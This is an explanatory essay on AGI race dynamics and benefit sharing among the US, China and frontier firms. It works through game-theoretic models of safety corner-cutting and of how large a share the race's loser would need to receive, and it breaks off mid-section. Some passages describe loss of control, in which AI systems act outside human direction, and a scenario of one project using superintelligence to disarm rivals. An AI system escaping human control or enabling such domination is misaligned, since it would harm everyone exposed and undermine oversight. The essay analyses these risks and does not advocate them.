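# Sharing the benefits and risks of AGI among competing states and firms

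## Who is competing to build AGI, and what "multipolar" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it with their governments' encouragement. No authority stands above those governments. If the companies succeed, the profits could be enormous, whoever controls the system could gain great military and political power, and the dangers would reach countries that had no part in the work. For about twenty years, philosophers, economists and people inside the companies have argued over who should get the gains, who should control the technology, and what the rest of the world can ask for in return for the risk it runs.

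### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and the paper suggests the gap could perhaps be as large as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. Rendall and his co-authors expect that superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, because designing AI is intellectual work, and a system that does it well helps to build a better one, which can then do the same. Sceptics reply that good ideas still take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday use.

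The strongest models of late 2026 have led to disputes over the definition of AGI. In September, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI with puzzles and games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can solve completely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that presents the game to the model and keeps its notes) and 99.9% with a harness that let it use OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call Astra AGI even on the higher score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder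 Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch of the same model with "Welcome to the AGI era". The next day, Bauschard (2026) pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was not a formal announcement that OpenAI had built AGI. In November Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter on the uses of AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against a narrower definition of AGI, which required a model to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model "almost" met it. It did expert work in several fields but still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. His definition also left out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs.

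The parties measure AGI differently. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), OpenAI goes by the economic value of the work a system can do, ARC Prize's François Chollet by how efficiently it learns, Google DeepMind by its profile across cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by how far it speeds up research. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. This has already mattered in at least one contract, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which once contained provisions that the arrival of AGI would trigger. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the trigger. Any treaty or pledge that takes effect "when AGI arrives" will face the same difficulty, and its drafters may do better to tie it to something outsiders can count, such as profits or chips.

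### The competitors

A frontier developer is a firm or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of test scores, provides a rough list of the main frontier developers as of late November 2026.

| Developer | Country | Newest model in ARC Prize's table | Date in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 | 17 November |
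| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | 15 October |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.7 | 21 September |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 16 July |

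OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are ahead of the others on ARC-AGI-3. Several smaller American firms also appear in the table.

Training and running such models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which covers buildings and equipment. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. That is about 0.6% of last year's world output, which was $118 trillion according to the World Bank figure quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Some of the spending goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

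Revenue is growing fast too, but it lags behind the commitments, and the wealth that many proposals would divide is still mostly a forecast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and some of them running to 2045. Its operating margin in the latest quarter was minus 3%. In the latest quarter, the four cloud companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated in cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

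The US and Chinese governments can influence the companies developing AGI. A host government can subsidise a company, buy its shares, hamper its competitors, forbid it to sell a product, or insist on precautions against spies. But *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) reports that, as of 2025, no national government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier project of its own. Politicians in Washington talk of a race. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the contest is less symmetrical than American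 speeches suggest.

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population and China roughly 17%, so nearly four in five people live in countries without a leading developer. Some of them live in middle powers, states such as Japan, Canada or Brazil that have economic or diplomatic weight. The governments of these states still have some influence, because they can regulate AI products sold in their territory, buy shares in the developers, and press their case in Washington. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres that developers have put inside their borders. A poor country with a small market and no investment fund has far fewer options.

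### Two meanings of "multipolar"

Writers on this subject use "multipolar" for two different situations. In a multipolar race, several states or firms compete to build AGI. In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors hold AGI and none can dictate to the rest. A multipolar race need not lead to a multipolar outcome, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose five companies are racing to build AGI and one succeeds eight months before the others. That company's government takes over the system and uses it to disable the rival projects before they finish. The race was multipolar, but a single actor ends up in charge. Now suppose instead that the five companies merge their work into one joint laboratory, which completes AGI and gives a full working copy to each of five governments, none of them strong enough to command the others. The outcome is multipolar even though there was only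 one project.

The difference matters for policy because a measure that improves one situation may worsen the other. Merging all the competitors, for example, would remove the pressure to hurry but leave one organization in control of the finished system. Bostrom faces this choice in his proposal for widely owned AGI companies, which he sketches in two versions, one with a single leading firm and one with several. A lone firm can decline to make a product it thinks is harmful, whereas if there are several firms, a competitor may make it instead. But competition among several firms would eliminate some of the profits that a monopolist would keep. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

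### The singleton and the origin of the debate

The opposite of a multipolar outcome is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

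A singleton can be democratic, and it can exist without a government in the usual sense. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. The number of AGI systems therefore doesn't determine whether an outcome is a singleton or multipolar, since fifty states could each hold one and still form a singleton if a body above them could make them all obey its rules.

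Bostrom argued that all singletons can solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot. His examples included arms races and a state or small group using a decisive technological lead to take enormous resources for itself. An agency with such a lead might itself become a singleton, but he observed that a singleton created beforehand could have divided the benefits more fairly. The danger is that a singleton might be bad. People can emigrate from a badly run country, and the country can fall behind its neighbours or copy their reforms, but none of these remedies exists when there is only one power. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open.

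His book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the idea in the context of machine intelligence. By 2018 the discussion had moved towards practical diplomacy. That year the Foresight Institute, a non-profit focused on future technologies, held a workshop on AGI and the great powers, with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and several universities. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the resulting white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, advised the parties to cooperate first on concrete, low-stakes matters, so that habits and institutions of cooperation would exist when the stakes rose.

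### What there is to distribute

Benefit sharing means deliberately transferring AI's gains, ownership or use to people or states that would otherwise receive little. The most obvious thing to share is money, which includes profits, taxes on those profits, and payments by companies or governments. If profits became a noticeable share of world output, writers on the subject would call them a windfall.

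Owning shares in a developer does not guarantee much control over it, as Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows. The company and its selling shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Up to 20% of the shares on offer were for retail investors, Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Buyers got a claim on future profits but very little control. Under the structure in the company's filing, as Observer describes it, a special share gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

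People can also use the technology without owning any of it. Most are customers, on terms the developer sets and can change. Anthropic, for instance, offers one version of its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has vetted for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, give users more independence if they have enough computing power.

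Exposure to harm differs from the other three because nobody distributes it on purpose. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could cause a war by making states fear that the balance of power is about to turn against them. They also warn of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct them. Either disaster would reach a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares and has never used a frontier model. Since the risk cannot be divided into equal portions, sharing it in practice means reducing it, compensating the people exposed to it, or giving them some influence over the decisions that create it.

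### Few decisions, wide effects

Most of the world lacks that influence. A few executives and boards make the important choices, such as how large a model to train, how long to test it and whom to sell it to, and the governments of two countries can overrule them. Even if American citizens had perfect democratic control over every American developer, 95.8% of humanity would have no part in that control, by Bostrom's figures.

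Within a country, the law can settle a conflict between a company and the people it endangers. Countries have no common ruler to settle conflicts between them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. The United States cannot pass a law that binds a laboratory in Hangzhou, and China cannot inspect one in San Francisco without American permission.

This affects companies when they consider slowing down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. On the day Anthropic went public, he promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the company's prospectus closely a few weeks earlier, concluded in *Anthropic Files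 Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would not slow the general pace on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself. Amodei's promise is compatible with Mowshowitz's conclusion, because a company can hold back a model that worries it and still stay in the race. But Anthropic cannot make Google or DeepSeek wait, and no body has the authority to order all three to do so.

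## How racing cuts safety, and whether sharing the prize helps

When nobody can make all the developers wait, each has to guess what the others will do. A company that spends six more months testing a model gives its competitors six months to pass it. Rendall and colleagues observe that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely. They expect a race to take time and resources away from safety research and to encourage secrecy, which would make the risks harder to debate in public. If many groups compete, the least cautious may determine the danger for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. The people behind several of these programmes dismissed concerns about safety.

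Researchers can examine this pressure with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The models are very simple, and researchers pick many of the numbers for convenience, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is. They are better for isolating causes. In particular, we can use them to calculate whether a competitor would take fewer risks if it knew it would get part of the prize even after losing the race.

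### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report later published in a journal in 2016, introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

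A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins safely when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − d. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins, the AI is safe with probability s, and the trailing team expects s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

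s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses s = min(1, d/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4, and at e = 0.2 it reaches 1 and the danger disappears. Any risk comes from the team already in front. The trailing team never builds anything, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader cut its precautions.

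Armstrong and colleagues also examined the effects of adding teams and giving them more information. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling. The higher the ceiling, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the ceiling is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
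|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster, and so does giving teams more information. Teams that know nothing about their position weigh the average case, but once they can see one another's capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk. Adding competitors can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With a capability ceiling of 4 and enmity of 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Full knowledge can also be safer than partial knowledge when both the ceiling and enmity are low.

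The paper suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Dividing the prize would have a similar effect. If the winner kept 90% and the loser received 10%, the loser would get one-ninth as much as the winner, so enmity (e) would be 0.89. A leader ahead by 0.2 would then choose a safety level of about 0.22, hardly more than without sharing. A 60–40 split would lower e to 0.33 and raise safety to 0.6. Small shares do little to raise safety in this model or in a newer one with quite different assumptions.

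### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

It seems natural that a terrible enough danger would make everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Tan works on finance at Macquarie University, and his paper, a draft from May 2026, considers two states that are close to AGI and must decide whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs an investment, I. With probability p the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the follower receives a share S and the leader the rest. With probability 1 − p the system causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are

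leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, it subtracts one from the other, and D cancels.

If I = 1, p = 0.8, D = 10 and the winner takes the whole prize of 3, the leader expects to lose by deploying, with a payoff of 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6. The follower expects −2, so the leader is better off by 1.4. If D rises to 100, the payoffs fall to −18.6 and −20, but the leader is still better off by 1.4.

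Tan derives three thresholds for V, the smallest prize at which deployment makes sense on three different tests.

| Test | Threshold for V | Value when I = 1, p = 0.8, D = 10, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following (preemption) | I / ((1 − 2S)p) | 1.25 |
| The leader expects at least to break even | (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p) | 3.75 |
| The two sides together expect at least to break even (the social optimum) | (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p | 6.25 |

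For any prize between 1.25 and 3.75, each state would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger D widens it, because only the break-even threshold rises. His proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion holds. Between 3.75 and 6.25, the leader expects a net gain, but only because it ignores the catastrophe it might inflict on the other state.

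He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike expects to survive, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to refrain. In his AGI race, a country that refrains still faces the rival's AGI and the catastrophe it causes. He concludes that "warning shots" (serious but survivable AI accidents) would not slow the race unless they led governments to change the payoffs.

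Greater fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's would be. Leading then seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and this benefit grows with D. If a state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, its preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. At D = 100 the threshold is negative, and the state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it just to stop its rival from deploying. Tan finds similar reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing partly by pointing to their competitors' faults.

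*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), also finds that firms race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Consolidation, limits on resources and other policies can help in some of the cases they study. Tan's result therefore doesn't depend entirely on his particular equations, though both papers rest on assumptions about how firms or states behave.

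### How large a share the loser would need

In Tan's model the cause of the trouble is the difference between winning and losing, so he proposes to narrow it. The necessary share follows from setting the preemption threshold equal to the social one:

I / ((1 − 2S)p) = (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p

The p in the denominators cancels, and solving for S gives

S* = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D).

With the same numbers, S* is 2 divided by 5, or 0.4. The follower would have to receive 40% of the prize.

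| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 4.17 | 6.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| 0.3 | 3.13 | 5.36 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 12.50 | 6.82 | 6.25 |

Sharing a tenth of the prize makes almost no difference. Most of the improvement comes between 30% and 40%. All three thresholds meet at 40%. They would meet at S* whatever numbers one chose, because the two payoffs add up to zero at the social threshold, and if leading and following are also equally good, each payoff must be zero.

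The required share depends heavily on how safe people think the technology is. If p rises to 0.95, S* falls to 0.25. If D rises to 100 instead, S* becomes 0.49, and it approaches one half as D grows further. A race that threatens everyone's survival therefore calls for an almost equal split. S* stays just below half because only the leader has paid for the investment.

Above S*, deployment comes later than the social optimum. Tan would accept this as insurance, because nobody knows p or D and he thinks the benefits lost to delay can be recovered later. But they can't be recovered for people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have cured. At a share of 45% or more, each side may also prefer to let the other pay for the work, and AGI that would benefit both might be delayed for years.

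A second weakness of sharing is that it does nothing to reassure a government that believes its rival will lose control of the system. If the follower gets its 40% but each state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, as before, the preemption threshold is only 2.78 instead of 6.25.

Tan's other remedy is to charge a developer that deploys an unsafe system. Only that developer would pay, so this cost wouldn't cancel out. To match the social threshold, the charge would have to be 2D, which is 20 in the example, or twenty times the investment. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could put up such a sum for a global catastrophe. He recommends dividing the prize and requiring smaller deposits, which developers would pay in advance and forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate.

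### Does holding back reduce the danger?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion with their own model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, which published the report after an outside economist and a RAND colleague reviewed it. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, less than one half.

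Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from a half to three quarters, which is worth a quarter of the difference between A and B, or 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is 3, accelerating against a cautious rival leaves a country worse off. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by departing from it alone. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, so the countries face a coordination problem.

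In general, restraint can hold in this game when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c. Sharing also helps here. If the winner hands over 3, A falls to 7 and B rises to 5. The gain from accelerating then drops from 2 to 0.5, so even a shared cost of 1 is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

But if the rival is already accelerating, the shared cost arises either way, so it cancels from the comparison, just as D does in Tan's model. In the original example, accelerating in reply is always worth 2, even if c is 1,000. The RAND game includes Tan's result as one of its cases.

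Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which each round has some chance of producing AGI and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until then. Suppose each country keeps to one pace throughout, with A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, restraint holds only if steady development earns 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 1 more. Restraint is therefore easier to establish while AGI seems distant. But it is doubtful that steady development earns more in the meantime, at least for a company whose customers want the newest model.

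*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control, or pause to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and has the same role as enmity in Armstrong's model. Unlike Armstrong's model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. It has four "worlds", which depend on the harm from a catastrophe and how far ahead the leader is. The paper's formulas give these boundaries when the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The harm is a multiple of what a safe win is worth.

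| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, states level | Cost of catastrophe, leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

On these assumptions, someone who thinks human extinction would be more than nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good should favour a pause in either case. A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a pause easier. If the states are level and W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower boundary of the Trust world drops from 1.6 to 0.8 and the upper boundary from 8.9 to 5.9.

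Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. They point to open letters from researchers, the creation of government safety institutes and polls, including one from 2023 in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence is more about opinion than about what the American and Chinese governments would do, and the authors accept that competition still dominates. Their model still differs greatly from Tan's, because a frightening accident would move states towards a pause, whereas in Tan's it would not change the decision to deploy.

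The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether one side's waiting changes the total risk. In Tan's comparison, if one state doesn't deploy, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting changes only who wins. In the model of Roussel and his co-authors, when the states are level, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if both race, about 12% if only one does, and zero if neither does. Pausing alone helps in this model because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of finishing first with a safe system. That is a generous definition of a pause, since a state that had truly stopped work would have no chance of finishing first. Its restraint would leave the risk at 15%, and the harm from a catastrophe would again cancel out of the comparison between racing and pausing. An agreement to pause could still be stable, but no state would have reason to pause alone.

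A small change to Tan's payoffs covers both views and the cases between them. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys at once if a state holds back, and suppose that if neither deploys, both stay where they are. If the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − p)D) / p. This equals Tan's 1.25 when r is 1 and his break-even threshold of 3.75 when r is 0. If the rival is very likely but not certain to deploy, with r = 0.9, the threshold is only 1.5 when D is 10 but rises to 3.75 when D is 100. The risk of a very large catastrophe therefore affects the decision to deploy again, even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the rival would also wait.

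So Tan is right about a state that is sure its rival will deploy tomorrow, but his opponents are right if the rival is waiting to see what the state does. Tan draws a similar distinction when he says that the RAND report deals with the choice before a race begins, while he deals with a race already under way. In his model, safety research improves p over time, so delay by both sides would be valuable, but the comparison that gives the preemption threshold leaves out mutual delay.

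Which description fits the United States and China is a factual question, and several writers dispute the more pessimistic answer. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma, in which rational states would prefer to cooperate if they could rely on each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote Rendall's paper, add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a government that speeds up because it assumes its rival is determined to race may cause that rival to do so. Both papers circulated as preprints.

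Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their opponents. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a preprint, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it built up a risk whose maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices tended to persist, and both the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind influenced what people did. Appetite for risk alone couldn't explain the results. Each participant bore only the risk of their own choices, so the experiment did not test what happens when a disaster strikes both sides. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also assumes that only those who skip precautions face the danger. When risk is private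 in this way, the harm from a disaster doesn't cancel out, and caution protects whoever exercises it.

The effect of stopping also depends on which firm stops. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economics preprint about competing firms, the current risk depends only on the most advanced technology in existence, so a firm in third place would not change it by stopping. If the leader stopped, the risk would not grow until a competitor passed it, which would at least give everyone more time. Once every firm has stopped, the risk disappears, and all of them keep earning from what they have already built. Firms therefore give up less by stopping than states do in Tan's model, where a state that doesn't deploy gets nothing unless its rival shares.

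### What a promise to share would have to include

All these models support the idea that competitors take fewer risks when losing is less painful. Turning that idea into an actual promise is much harder.

Money is only part of what the winner of an AGI race might gain. Tan sets S at about zero because he assumes that the winner would dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically, though whether a lead would bring that much power is disputed. His proposed remedy is the Windfall Clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose a government values the prize as 40% money and 60% security and status. If the winner promised to hand over half the money, S would be 0.2, and in the running example the preemption threshold would rise only from 1.25 to 2.08. The winner would have to hand over all the money to reach the necessary 0.4. Money alone could not satisfy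 a government that cared even more about power. It would also need some assurance about its security, such as access to the system or a say in how the winner used it.

The rival also has to believe the promise. If both governments think a promised share of 40% has only an even chance of being paid, whichever government wins, it is worth 20% to them, and the threshold is again 2.08. The promise is especially hard to believe because the winner would have to pay after becoming much stronger than the state it owed. A company's pledge also does not bind the company's government, which might take over the system before any profits appeared.

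It also matters who receives the money. Tan treats the Windfall Clause as a payment to the loser of the race, but its full title refers to distributing AI's benefits "for the common good", which suggests paying humanity at large. Suppose both competitors pledge 40% of the prize to people in other countries. The winner keeps 60%, the loser still gets nothing, and the preemption threshold is 2.08, against 6.25 if the same 40% went to the loser. To get the same effect, the winner would have to give 80% to the outsiders. Paying outsiders works half as well because it reduces the winner's gain but doesn't compensate the loser. If only one side makes the pledge, its rival has as much reason to hurry as before.

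There may be excellent moral reasons to give money to Malawi or Bangladesh, but supporters of a scheme designed mainly for fairness to the world's poor should not also claim that it would end the race between the United States and China. A single scheme might do both, but it would have to set aside a large share for the competitors, and many people would find it odd to give the biggest payments to countries that are already rich or powerful.

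The problem may be easier for companies. Two firms can exchange shares, license each other's models or merge, and courts can enforce the contracts. A firm whose shareholders own a third of its competitor has less to fear from coming second. It also has less reason to compete on price, which is why competition authorities usually object to such arrangements. These arrangements would not help if the companies' governments regarded each other as enemies.

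### How much of the race is rhetoric?

The discussion so far assumes that there is a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race can itself raise the risk of conflict and encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, even where the competition is less intense than the talk suggests. They acknowledged that some competition was real, since companies were competing for a limited number of skilled researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. But they thought researchers should look for other ways to describe AI development that would favour collaboration.

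Some of the people who describe AI as a race profit from the description. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes technology companies promoting a contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. A company that wants subsidies or fewer rules has an obvious motive to make such claims. That motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence, but the claims could still be true. Chatham House (2023), a British research institute, listed the belief that AI development is a race among states as one of four assumptions policymakers should question.

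Companies' spending makes it clear that they are competing. The evidence about governments is weaker, particularly for China. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China has yet decided to race to superintelligence. The models show why a mistake on this point would be dangerous. By Tan's reasoning, an American official who is certain that China will deploy at the first opportunity should ignore the size of the possible catastrophe. If that official thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that China would wait as long as the United States did, and D were 100, the prize would have to be three times as large to justify going first.

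## Whether a lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance

Tan assumes that whoever wins the race to AGI will dominate everyone else. Writers on the subject usually call the advantage this would require a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in defining it as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. The holder might choose not to use such an advantage, or might have it only briefly. For dominance to last, the leader must either stay far ahead or use a temporary lead to stop its rivals from recovering.

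### From the first AGI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a single project could come to rule the world without intending to. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it presents the note as unfinished work. It starts from the project's need to decide whom the AGI will obey. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI does what its makers intend, the board then controls it and every later system it helps to design.

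The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that superintelligence soon follows. Unless others acted at once, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls these examples speculative. The project could also choose to give its power away, for instance by publishing the model.

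A lead in AGI would become lasting dominance only if the intelligence explosion were fast, lasted a long time and needed little help from outsiders. Nobody knows whether it would be like that. A private company is the least likely to achieve such dominance, because its government has far more force and could take the company over. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until they received a copy of the model. An alliance of governments would be harder to restrain, especially if it included the whole chip industry.

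### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

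The survey records only opinions, and coding is just one part of research. If AI did half the work of developing a new model instantly and the other half took as long as before, development would be twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to remove 90% of the time, including time spent waiting for experiments and long training runs to finish. A company could therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still improve its models only a little faster.

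It is also unclear whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner (2025), who point to diminishing returns from extra computing power and data. If these returns keep falling, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. AI might get round this problem by finding more efficient algorithms, at least until those also became harder to find.

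### How a few months' lead could grow

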